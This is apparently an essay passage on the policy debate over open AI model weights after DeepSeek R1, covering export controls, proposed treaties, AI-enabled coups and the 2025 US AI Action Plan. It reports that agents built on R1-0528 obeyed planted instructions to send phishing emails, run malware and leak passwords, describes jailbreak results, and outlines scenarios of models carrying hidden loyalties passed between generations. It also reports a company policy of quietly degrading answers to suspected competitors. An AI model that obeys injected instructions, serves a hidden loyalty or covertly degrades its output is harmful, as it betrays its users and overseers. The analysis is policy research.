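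Meta's terms for Llama 2 had excluded the largest companies and barred people from training other language models on its output. DeepSeek invited people to train other models on R1's output, telling them to "Distill & commercialize freely!" However, R1 is not fully open. According to OSAI Index's *DeepSeek R1*, DeepSeek disclosed little about the training data beyond the amount, which for the base model was 14.8 trillion tokens of Chinese and English.

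Before R1, the American argument about open weights had mostly been about Meta. Protesters could stand outside Meta's office, and California's legislators could try to hold it responsible for other people's copies of its models, but they had no such leverage over DeepSeek. The United States had also restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, so R1 looked like evidence against export controls as well as against regulating open-weight developers at home. *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, described the release as "contrary to what export controls promised". DeepSeek's app went to the top of Apple's download chart, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value in a day. Safety groups responded within weeks, but several barely mentioned that the weights were public.

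### Amodei on chips

About a week after R1's release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for tighter export controls on chips in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He did not discuss open weights.

He first argued that DeepSeek's low training cost fit the existing trend. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year. DeepSeek trained V3, R1's base model, up to a year after American companies trained theirs, so an equally good model should have cost about a quarter as much. V3 was somewhat worse, which he counted as another factor of two, so a cost as low as an eighth of the American figure would fit the trend. Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that means $40 million, an eighth would be $5 million, and DeepSeek reported about $6 million.

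DeepSeek probably spent very little to turn V3 into R1. It used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for chains of reasoning that lead to good answers. In early 2025, every company was spending so little on this stage of training that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Amodei called this a temporary "crossover point" and expected it to end as companies spent hundreds of millions and then billions.

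He was mainly concerned about future AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything, which he thought would need millions of chips and most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have the chips. If China got them too, he feared that it would put more of its talent and money into military uses and take the lead. DeepSeek reportedly owned about 50,000 chips worth roughly $1 billion, but he said export controls were never meant to stop purchases on that scale, since a country can hide $1 billion of trade much more easily than $100 billion.

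A reader could accept all of this and still have no answer to the publication of R1. Controls that worked exactly as Amodei hoped would keep China out of the very largest training runs, while Chinese companies went on publishing models somewhat behind the American ones. He was worried about the power of the Chinese state, and would presumably have worried just as much if DeepSeek had kept R1 private. The other danger did come up in an interview with ChinaTalk in February, which covered DeepSeek's willingness to generate information about bioweapons. (Tighter controls would also hold back one of Anthropic's competitors, though he said DeepSeek itself was not the target.)

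He expected the gap in chips to grow greatly. So far this has not clearly widened the gap in models. In April 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, and Amodei had estimated that V3 was seven to ten months behind.

### Hendrycks on weights

In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety agreed with Amodei about chips but pointed out, as he had not, that nobody can cut off people who misuse R1 on their own machines. Google had just reported that government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries were using its Gemini model, mostly as a research assistant. The publicly available jailbreaks they tried had failed, and Google had closed accounts linked to misuse. The center also accepted that China would have very capable models and that any strategy for AI safety had to allow for this.

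Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, went much further in March in a paper with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) mainly describes how great powers might deter each other from racing to build an AI that would let one of them dominate the rest. Each would threaten to sabotage the others' projects, for example by hacking a data centre. But terrorists are much harder to deter, so Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted governments to keep dangerous AI away from them, as governments do with enriched uranium.

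That led them to rank a rival superpower stealing an American model as a smaller threat than a company publishing one that could help make weapons of mass destruction. They advised companies to protect their weights against terrorists and rogue employees, but not to try to keep out the best intelligence services. Keeping those services out would take years and might mean removing Chinese nationals, who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. This ranking is hard to accept for someone who believes China is the main danger, but it makes more sense to someone thinking about Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 13 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

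They proposed an international agreement not to publish the weights of models as capable as expert virologists. For models below such thresholds, they wanted developers to weigh risks against benefits case by case, and conceded that publishing weights has "clear benefits" and can advance safety research. They objected to promising in advance to publish everything.

In the same paper they dismissed a voluntary pause in AI development. They doubted that rival powers would hold back, because armies want the abilities a pause would forbid, and they expected a treaty on a pause to be "toothless" because compliance could not be verified. They thought a treaty on publishing would do better because no government gains when terrorists get these abilities, and they compared it to the United States helping to secure Russia's uranium after the Soviet Union collapsed. They could have added that a country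 can hide a training run but not a public download, so everyone would notice a breach, although too late to undo it.

The proposed agreement's weak point is its threshold, because it does not specify which test to use. Hendrycks and his co-authors wrote that some leading models without safeguards already beat experts on numerous virology benchmarks. By that measure, closed models had reached the threshold by March 2025 and open ones would soon follow. If the test is whether a novice can do the laboratory work, a 2026 trial in which language models did not significantly help novices finish such tasks suggests that the models of mid-2025 still fell short.

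### MIRI and the Future of Life Institute on the race

The Future of Life Institute objected in its newsletter *The AI 'Shadow of Evil'* (2025) to coverage of R1 as a round in a contest between the United States and China. "We urgently must move away from this framing", its staff wrote, because countries that compete without adequate safety rules have a growing incentive to cut corners. They asked both governments to prioritize reducing risk, together if possible, but made no requests about model weights. Two years earlier, the institute had made proposals to the EU that would probably have stopped developers from publishing general-purpose models there.

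MIRI's researchers also objected to the race, and wanted to stop it altogether. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, gave the views of MIRI's technical governance team rather than of the whole organization. They wanted governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to halt dangerous AI work worldwide, and eventually to use it for as long as safety research needed, perhaps decades. They compared this with three alternatives: a US government project to build superintelligence first, the present light regulation of private companies, and mutual threats of sabotage like those Hendrycks and colleagues described. Their ratings were judgements, not measurements:

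| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Lock-in" means a lasting bad order, such as a global dictatorship. Light regulation is the only path rated high for misuse, and Barnett and Scher expected it to include the open release of highly capable models.

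MIRI's researchers had a second reason to oppose such releases, one more important to their plan for a halt. A published model that can help with AI research lets many more people work at the frontier, and a halt would have to cover all of them. The researchers therefore suggested judging a model partly by whether the world could still carry out a halt after its release. This concern added to MIRI's worry in 2024 about what a published model might do in careless hands.

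R1 mattered to this plan because the plan depended on the size of the American lead. Barnett and Scher thought that with a large lead the United States could pause alone for a while and use the time to negotiate, but that with a small lead or none, China would have to pause too.

In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2025) thought a small lead might make an agreement easier to reach. They accepted Amodei's view that R1 was on trend, then asked what would follow if China had caught up. They imagined a ten-mile race in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should run if the opponent starts ten miles from it, but two runners at the same starting line should agree to cancel the race.

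They also considered the objection that rewards grow disproportionately with a lead in AI, so that being 10 percent ahead might be worth four times as much as being 5 percent ahead. They replied that even then, the first steps away from a tie are worth the least, and an opponent can match them. They proposed a joint US-Chinese laboratory that would stay ahead of every other developer, which would reduce the need to monitor the others. This might preserve the balance of power, but it would do little about misuse. An attacker could download R1 even though it was probably not the best model in the world in January 2025.

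### The welcome for R1

In *Three Takeaways from DeepSeek's Big Week*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote that China was catching up and that open-weight models were turning the underlying model into a commodity, which is good for people who build applications on top. Ng also runs a fund that starts such companies. He argued that if the United States kept obstructing open models, China would come to dominate this part of the industry, and businesses would end up using models that reflected Chinese values. Connor Leahy, one of EleutherAI's founders, responded with alarm in a Spectator article called *DeepSeek shows the stakes for humanity couldn't be higher*.

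R1 also gave safety researchers access that OpenAI did not. Amodei pointed out that o1 showed users only its final answer, while R1 displayed its reasoning. Because R1's weights were also public, outsiders could compare its written reasoning with its internal computations, and could retrain it to see how its reasoning changed. Millidge had said this kind of work depended on open releases, and it was now possible on a model close to the frontier.

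### What the tests found

On 30 September 2025, the US government reported its own tests in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI, which is part of NIST, compared R1, its May update R1-0528 and the later V3.1 with the American models GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI considered R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

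In the second security test, CAISI planted malicious instructions to divert agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to obey as those running on leading American models, and in the simulation some sent phishing emails, ran malware or handed over users' passwords. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

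The jailbreak result is weaker evidence about open weights than the size of the gap suggests. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself, so the test did not include any filters on DeepSeek's own service. A determined attacker with the weights can remove the refusals anyway, as CAISI acknowledged when it assessed GLM-5.2 in 2026. The 94 percent figure mostly shows how little effort an attacker needed to jailbreak R1-0528.

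The hijacking result is more worrying for ordinary users, because the victims are honest people and businesses that chose a free model. The number of such users was growing, as NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January. These findings support Ng's case for American open models, provided that they resist hijacking better. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded instead that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", which foreshadowed the 2026 argument over banning Chinese models.

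### Whether R1 made American restrictions pointless

On 31 January, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warned that some people would treat R1 as a reason to end domestic oversight and let the largest technology companies grow more powerful (Wheeler, 2025).

The argument against an American ban on publishing weights is that if a Chinese company will publish a model anyway, the ban holds back American developers and protects nobody. This is right for models no better than R1.

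For models better than R1, it is wrong, or at least premature, to say that American restrictions on open weights are pointless. OpenAI had announced o3 a month before R1 appeared, and Goldstein and Salib considered o3 far ahead. If OpenAI had published o3's weights, attackers would have had them well before any Chinese developer could release a model as good. After R1, an American restriction could still delay access to a dangerous ability, probably by months, but could not prevent it for long. Chinese developers may also have relied on American models. OpenAI claimed, without publishing evidence, that DeepSeek had trained its model on the output of an OpenAI model.

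The reply that R1 made international agreement more urgent is sound, because one country's rules could no longer keep an ability private for long. But R1 did not make an agreement easier to enforce. A ban on publishing weights fails if a single capable developer ignores it, and according to CSIS, three other Chinese laboratories announced rivals to o1 within days of R1. The proposal from Hendrycks and colleagues looks the most achievable, since it would let both governments keep their most powerful models and would only bar them from giving the dangerous ones away. They would still have to agree on which models are dangerous.

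## 2025: power concentration as a safety reason for open weights

The agreement that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed would leave the most dangerous models in the hands of the companies that built them and some governments. Some people who worry about severe harm from AI think this is dangerous too, because a few people with sole control of very powerful AI could take over and stay in power. They see open weights as protection against that. Jeremy Howard and Vitalik Buterin each described this fear in 2023, and in April 2025 the research organization Forethought described in much more detail how such a takeover might happen. Of the three, only Howard made a case for publishing the most powerful models.

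### Howard's case for open models

Howard co-founded fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning. In May 2023, as the Center for AI Safety's extinction warning came out, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology rather than from the technology itself. Six weeks later, in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) used this argument to oppose licensing AI developers. He was responding to "Frontier AI Regulation", a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and possibly licences to develop them.

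Howard thought nobody could guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe, any more than a manufacturer can guarantee that nobody will use a computer for blackmail. A regulator who insists on a guarantee will have to keep the weights from the public and allow only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT. People inside the company can still fine-tune the full model, study its internals and use it to build a better one. Anyone else who wants to compete has to steal the weights, spend perhaps $100 million on training, or get a job at the company or the licensing board. Howard expected criminals, rich companies and governments to get full access while everyone else had only the restricted version.

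He then argued that if AI progress levelled off, the proposed rules would do modest harm, and ordinary liability law could deal with misuse. But if AI became the most powerful technology in history, the possibility that had prompted the rules, he thought they would reserve it for a few companies and create an imbalance that could destroy society.

Howard argued that if the most powerful models were open source, most people would use them "to create, and to protect". He conceded that open source was "not a silver bullet", but he named no level of ability at which publishing should stop. He wanted governments to regulate high-risk uses, protect equipment such as DNA printers, and make people disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. He also thought there was plenty of time, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1 percent. That forecast now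 looks far too confident.

### Buterin's fear of a monopoly

Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, took extinction more seriously. *My techno-optimism* (2023) cited a survey in which machine-learning researchers put the chance of extinction at 5 to 10 percent on average. But he distrusted plans to reduce the risk by giving advanced AI to one company or international body. OpenAI was serving more than 100 million customers with 500 employees, and he feared that similar tools would let 500 officials, or a board of five, control a whole country. Rulers have always needed people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse, but robots might not.

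He polled people on social media about nine versions of a choice between letting one group have a ten-year head start on advanced AI and making everyone wait ten years. Most people chose to wait in all nine. (The polls were small, and presumably reached mainly people who already followed him.)

Buterin said little about weights. He asked whether a ban on "extremely advanced AI research" might be more popular if governments also required developers to open-source the models that remained legal. Such a ban would forbid the models Howard was asking about. Most of the essay is about speeding up defensive technology, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, an approach he calls d/acc. His January 2025 follow-up also concentrated on other measures. *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc: one year later"* (ChainCatcher, 2025) reported that he proposed legal liability for users,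 deployers and developers, and a "soft pause" that could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent.

### Forethought on coups

A coup normally needs soldiers and officials to take part, or at least not to resist. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI better than top human experts at skills such as strategy, weapons design and hacking could remove that need, even in established democracies.

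In one scenario, a head of state replaces soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only the head of state. In another, a chief executive replaces employees with AI, then orders it to build a hidden loyalty to the executive into the next generation of models. Each generation passes the loyalty on, and it eventually reaches robots that the army buys. In a third, a few people keep the best AI for themselves and use it to design weapons or take over military machines that someone else has deployed.

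Publishing weights would affect each of these dangers differently. The middle column of this table is inferred from how weights work, and the last column lists some of Forethought's own recommendations.

| Danger | Likely effect of publishing weights | What Forethought recommends |
|---|---|---|
| AI workers that obey one leader | Little, and any leader could retrain the model to be obedient | Make AI follow the law, and let no one person direct enough military AI to stage a coup |
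| Hidden loyalties | Outsiders could look for them, but without the training data or code | Audit the models, the data and the code |
| Exclusive access | Ends it for that model, though not for the computing power to run it | Share AI capabilities with several independent groups |

Forethought's main recommendations include security strong enough to stop even senior executives from getting unauthorized access to models without guardrails. Publishing weights is not among them, and it would give everyone access to such a model. Forethought also advised governments to avoid a single centralized AI project unless they needed one to reduce other risks. Someone could accept its whole account of coups and still want the most capable models' weights kept private.

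### The argument and its first step

The power argument for open weights goes roughly like this:

1. A few people who control very powerful AI can dominate everyone else.
2. They can't do so, or not for long, if many other people have the same AI.
3. Publishing weights gives many other people the same AI.
4. The protection is worth the additional misuse.

Howard's essay supports every step. Buterin agreed about the danger of control by a few, but doubted that competing AIs would stay evenly matched.

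The danger Forethought describes requires AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025, and it is greater if one project is well ahead of the rest. But a case from 2026 shows what control by one company already involves. Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos, which can find and exploit software flaws by itself, too dangerous for general release. It gave access to selected partners, including Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase, to help them strengthen their defences. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the caution sensible. But one private company had decided whose infrastructure mattered, without any agreed rules for deciding, and anyone plotting a coup would have a reason to pressure or infiltrate that company.

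In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, described the other episode that summer. He wrote that Anthropic had a policy that could worsen its answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems, without telling them. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objected that "they assumed the decision was theirs to make".

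In both cases a company decided who could use a powerful tool and on what terms. That is far less power than controlling a country, and Anthropic's reversal suggests that public criticism can restrain a company that has competitors.

### Weights without the hardware

A company that publishes its best model still has its data centres. Forethought estimated that by 2030 AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of an AI as efficient as the human brain. Suppose a company that can run a million copies of a model publishes the weights, and a newspaper can afford to run a hundred. The newspaper gains a hundred expert assistants, which could transform its reporting, but the company still has 10,000 times as many.

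AI hardware is also concentrated in a small number of countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found commercial cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics chips that AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's large AI clusters, and China has about 15 percent.

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, nevertheless thinks open weights are one of the main ways for poorer countries to get AI of their own. They can't train a leading model, but they can download a smaller one and adapt it to run on ordinary servers. The price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 also fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. This answers much of the objection about hardware for running a school or a tax office, but it helps less against a rival with a million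 copies of a better model.

Companies also keep stronger models for their own use. In June 2026, in a thread that Willison (2026) quoted, Jeremy Howard criticized Anthropic for using its top model in its own frontier research while threatening to sabotage others who tried. Howard did not want to slow AI's improvement of itself, preferring to "open it up and democratize it". For companies that did want to slow it, he suggested that whichever one has the best model should not use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else should have access to it.

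Howard said that this rule would by definition stop the frontier from advancing, but that doesn't follow. If company B can use company A's leading model for research, B may build a better one. The rule would then stop B and let A resume. The rule might keep the companies level, which was Howard's other aim, but the frontier would keep moving.

Someone also has to pay for the next open model. Konwinski puts the full cost of training a frontier model in the billions of dollars. In their June 2026 essay *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, Asawa and Gonzalez doubt that private markets will fund enough attempts, because the return on a truly open model is uncertain. Wide access therefore depends on a few rich companies or states continuing to release open models. If they stop, people keep the copies they have, but those copies gradually fall behind newer models.

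### Whether wide access restrains the powerful

Even if open weights gave everyone the same AI, they would do more to limit a company's market power than to prevent someone from seizing a country. A free alternative directly limits a company's ability to raise prices, shut out rivals or dictate what people may discuss. The Future Society was concerned with this kind of market power when it warned NTIA about overly strict rules. But a newspaper running a hundred copies of the model couldn't stop an army of robots that obeys one person.

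Governments can also use open models against their own citizens. A ministry could fine-tune a downloaded model to search messages for signs of dissent, and no supplier could refuse the work or notice it. Forethought wanted companies' contracts with governments to include rules against helping with coups. It also listed terms of service that companies enforce technically as a safeguard that a leader cannot remove alone. A leader could avoid both by downloading a good enough model.

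Supporters of open weights can reply that a powerful state will train its own model even without them, whereas dissidents and journalists can't. This reply is probably right about China or the United States, but it is weaker for a small dictatorship that would otherwise have to rent its AI from foreign companies.

Buterin doubted that a balance between many AIs would last even if it began evenly. He cited Ethereum, where the most popular program for running the network once had over 70 percent of users. Its share fell below 45 percent only because people worked to reduce it. Buterin also expected that an AI able to improve itself could pull ahead very quickly, after which nothing would be strong enough to restore the balance. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the related argument that a small difference in intelligence may produce a very large difference in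 the power to attack.

Whether the balance holds therefore depends on how fast AI improves. If AI improves steadily, a public model four months behind the best one could still be useful for defence, but if the best model is improving itself, a four-month lag might make the public model irrelevant.

### Weighing power against misuse

*Mythos and AI-enabled coups* predicts that abilities like those of Mythos will eventually reach open models, and that a much smaller group could then disrupt a country at a critical moment. Open weights could therefore help conspirators outside government while weakening those inside it.

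*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* adds that nearly all the defences Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed assume that attackers do not have the weights. Howard replied to such worries by arguing that defenders are numerous and varied, and would have the same tools. This argument is more persuasive for software than for biology, where defences are slower.

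Gomes argues that restrictions would move risk rather than reduce it, by pushing people towards smuggled hardware, unapproved tools and providers not subject to Western rules. American prosecutors uncovered a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned AI tools. But the smuggling case concerns chips, and the survey mostly concerns public chatbots that employers had forbidden, so neither shows what would happen if governments restricted weights.

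Nobody has reliable numbers for this comparison, but invented ones can illustrate it. Suppose publishing a model's weights lowers the chance of a lasting dictatorship from 2 percent to 1.9 percent and raises the chance of a catastrophic attack from 1 percent to 1.2 percent. The developer should keep the weights private if the two outcomes are equally bad, but publish them if the dictatorship is three times as bad, perhaps because it could last for centuries. People who agree on these probabilities could therefore still disagree about whether to publish if they differ on how bad each outcome is.

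Saying that governments should avoid whatever they can't undo doesn't help much in choosing between open weights and regulation. Nobody can recall published weights, but Howard argued that regulation that gives a few companies power can't be undone either, because they will use that power to keep it.

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics seldom discuss these issues with each other. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and had a language model rate how much each engaged with the other field. About 95 percent barely engaged with it. Of the remaining 163, 72 presented the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 tried to connect them properly, and 32 attacked the other field's approach.

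A second model sorted the 163 papers into 15 themes. Only one theme, the boundary between openness and security, appeared at significantly different rates across the three groups. Many papers in the two friendlier groups discussed openness in terms of misuse and staged release. Some of the papers that connected the fields also asked who controls AI and who can afford to use it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think openness captures the main disagreement over how much central control of AI is justified, and that technical answers are still missing.

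No theme differed significantly between safety and ethics researchers, so this is not proof that the two fields are divided over openness. The sample is also small, and the sorting into themes was not checked against an independent reading.

### Limiting power without publishing weights

Asawa and Gonzalez describe a dilemma for anyone relying on open weights alone. If an open model is as good as the best closed ones, nobody can enforce safeguards on it, so Asawa and Gonzalez expect governments to block it. A weaker model avoids that problem but leaves the leading companies' power largely intact. They want institutions that work somewhere between secrecy and unrestricted release.

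One option is to share access with several groups that don't answer to each other. Project Glasswing did this on a small scale, and Özcan and colleagues propose letting researchers with verified credentials download some models. Forethought recommends sharing because it would end a small group's exclusive access without putting dangerous models in everyone's hands. However, whoever grants access over the internet can withdraw it, and someone preparing a coup would probably do so early. A group with its own copy of the weights would be better protected.

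Audits would help most with hidden loyalties. An auditor with the training data and code can look for things that are hard to find in the weights alone, so a good audit of a closed model could reveal more than publishing the weights of an open one. But the audit has to be independent, and Asawa and Gonzalez complain that companies still decide who tests their models, what the tests cover and how much the public learns. They point to medicine, where regulators and outside researchers help decide whether a company's drug is safe.

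Asawa and Gonzalez also want new non-profit institutions that do research at the frontier, train people and advise governments. They admit that the leading AI companies began with roughly this aim, before the cost of research led them to add profit-making businesses. To avoid this, they propose permanent funding from governments, industry and philanthropists. Konwinski proposes a similar shared research centre, with its own large-scale computing and access to the best models, but rejects "openness at all costs". Konwinski concedes that the centre could not match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes that having less money would push it towards methods those companies overlook.

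Gomes would leave weights public and put controls in the hardware. Chips could record what kind of work they are doing and limit large unverified jobs. Howard had already objected to similar proposals in 2023, arguing that enforcing them would mean monitoring people's personal computers. Restricting the controls to industrial hardware, as in Buterin's soft pause, avoids most of that problem but misses the small models that people run at home.

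Public oversight is difficult because heads of state are among the people Forethought considers most likely to stage a coup. Forethought therefore wants legislatures as well as executives to have staff who understand AI systems, and it wants governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier. These measures have to be in place before AI can help much with a coup, and they would do little in a country where one person already controls the legislature and the army.

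## July 2025: the US AI Action Plan endorses open weights

The Trump administration endorsed open weights in July 2025 because it wanted startups, universities and businesses around the world to build on American models, not because it feared that a few people with closed models might seize power. The endorsement was part of a general AI plan that several safety groups praised, although one of the best-known had asked for nearly the opposite policy on weights four months earlier.

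President Trump ordered the plan in January, and on 6 February the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what to put in it. People could write about any AI topic, but Mondaq's *Trump Administration Seeks Public Comments for AI Action Plan* (2025) reports that the office listed open-source development among those it was interested in. The government published 10,068 responses, according to NITRD, the federal office that collected them. That was about 30 times as many as NTIA had received a year before.

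### What safety groups asked for in March

The Future of Life Institute asked directly for limits on publishing weights. In *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*, Van Beek (2025) proposed that an expert body such as NIST decide which frontier models to put under export controls. It would consider whether a model could enable catastrophic cyberattacks or help terrorists build biological weapons, and what intelligence agencies knew about foreign adversaries. Van Beek accepted that publishing models can help research worldwide, but wrote that for these models "there should not be an open-source exception". Because foreigners can download any public file, the controls would in practice have prevented developers from publishing these models. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had asked NTIA only to prepare such controls.

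Van Beek also wanted every advanced AI system to have an off-switch that would halt it automatically when it behaved dangerously. As with the first version of SB 1047, a developer could not guarantee this for published copies. Van Beek's partial answer was to put controls in the chips that run the most dangerous models, so that the chips would stop working unless an authorized server regularly renewed their licence. This would affect a published copy only if it ran on such chips.

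To deal with concentrated power, Van Beek asked for closer antitrust scrutiny of mergers and of deals between AI developers and large technology companies. The institute shared Howard's worry about a few companies controlling AI but not his remedy. It had also adapted to its audience. Earlier in the year its staff had objected to treating AI as a contest with China, but now it offered advice on "maintaining global dominance".

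Anthropic (2025) was vaguer. It recommended export restrictions on "certain model weights" without specifying which ones or whether developers could still publish them. It argued mostly from the risk of theft, writing that a single stolen frontier model could badly undermine export controls on chips because the thief would get what the chips had produced. A rival that downloaded an equally good model would get the same thing, but Anthropic did not draw that conclusion.

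Anthropic came closest to addressing open weights when it discussed DeepSeek-R1. In Anthropic's tests, R1 had answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the person asking was plainly malicious. Anthropic did not think R1 itself had dangerous abilities, but it wanted the government to be able to quickly test any later model "released onto the open internet", whether foreign or American. The results could be used to warn hospitals and DNA suppliers, though they would come too late to keep the model private. Anthropic also asked the government to preserve the AI Safety Institute, which did this kind of testing.

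In 2024, the Center for AI Policy asked NTIA to keep the weights of high-risk models from spreading. The summary of its *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) instead puts outside security audits of advanced AI first, followed by measures such as hiring more agents to enforce chip controls, and does not mention weights. Audits could still matter for open models if they took place before release.

The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, based its recommendations on the strategy by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, which had called publishing a dangerous model a bigger threat than a rival power stealing one. But the nonproliferation section of *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI* is about chips. The abstract of MIRI's *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* lists "restricting dangerous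 AI proliferation" and coordinating with China among its subjects. The abstract does not say whether restricting proliferation covers published weights, but given what MIRI had told NTIA, it would be surprising if it did not.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research non-profit, took no position on open weights. IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) mentions open-source developers once, as people who might benefit from government research on evaluating and securing models. It also supports the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), through which MIRI had wanted researchers to get controlled access to models.

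### What the plan contains

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. According to Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025), the plan's support for open models was partly unexpected because some administration members worried that China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared.

*2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), reproduced in the AGORA database, argues in its section on open-source and open-weight AI that open models let startups avoid depending on one supplier, let businesses and governments use AI without sending sensitive data to another company, and let academics run rigorous experiments. It adds that American open models could become global standards, which gives them "geostrategic value". The plan says the decision to publish is "fundamentally up to the developer", but that the government should create a supportive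 environment for open models. The section does not discuss the risks of publishing weights.

It lists five actions:

| Action | Likely effect on open models |
|---|---|
| Develop spot and forward markets for computing power, so that buyers need not sign long contracts | Helps startups and academics, whether their models are open or closed |
| Give researchers more access to companies' computing, models, data and software through the NAIRR pilot | Helps research on both kinds of model |
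| Build a lasting organization to run NAIRR | The same |
| Publish a new national plan for AI research and development | Depends on what goes into it |
| Have NTIA bring people together to help smaller businesses adopt open models | Encourages use of open models directly |

Only the last action is specifically about open models. None of the five pays a company to publish weights or protects it from lawsuits if it does. Another part of the plan might have helped open developers more. It tells agencies to limit AI-related funding to states whose rules could make that funding less effective. A state that passed something like SB 1047 might have lost money, although Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* for the Institute for Law & AI, found it hard to identify significant funding of that kind.

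In 2024, NTIA chose to monitor open weights. A year later, the White House chose to promote them in its AI Action Plan, and gave NTIA the job of encouraging businesses to use open models. The change made little practical difference to developers at first, since neither policy would have delayed OpenAI's gpt-oss, which came out two weeks after the plan. It would matter if tests found that a model was dangerous, because the plan's section on open models has nothing like NTIA's thresholds for considering restrictions.

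### The parts that answered safety concerns

The administration kept much of the testing that NTIA had wanted. It told CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, to evaluate frontier models for cyber risks and for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Officials reasoned that the risks of American frontier models were "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries would soon have. NTIA had made nearly the same argument about closed models as a preview of open ones, but it wanted compulsory audits where the law allowed them, while CAISI would work in partnership with developers. The plan gave CAISI no new power to compel companies that refused.

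The plan would require institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that screen orders and check customers. Officials wanted to enforce this instead of relying on promises, and to help suppliers share information about suspicious buyers. Kapoor and colleagues had recommended controls of this kind. However, a supplier that does not sell to federally funded institutions could ignore the rule.

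The plan also included a research programme, led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, on interpretability, ways of controlling AI systems, and resistance to attack. Interpretability researchers usually need a model's weights, so the programme could help open-model research more than some of the five actions above.

These measures would help most when open models are well behind closed ones. They make some attacks harder and help the government notice a dangerous ability, but they don't let it stop a company from publishing a model that has it.

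### How safety groups responded

Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* described the plan as something "both AI safety groups and Marc Andreessen can get behind". Andreessen's investment firm had opposed SB 1047. But the safety groups' support for the plan's position on open weights was weaker than the quote suggests.

In *AI Safety Newsletter #60*, the Center for AI Safety called the plan's safety measures "a great step in the right direction". It warned that encouraging American companies to release open-weight models with dangerous capabilities would be bad policy, but said the plan's actions stopped short of this because they mostly gave resources to academics, who were unlikely to build frontier models. This seems right about NAIRR, but it is less reassuring about the plan's statement that developers decide whether to release their models, which applies to Meta and OpenAI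 as much as to universities. The center was more critical of the plan's proposal to export American AI systems to allies, which it feared could spread dangerous capabilities if those countries had poor security.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, came closer to backing the section. In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, he called the first three actions purely good and was indifferent to the fourth. He was unsure whether the fifth meant helping small businesses start using AI, which he welcomed, or steering them from closed models to open ones. He thought the latter would be a mistake because closed models were better and because businesses used to open models might later switch to Chinese ones.

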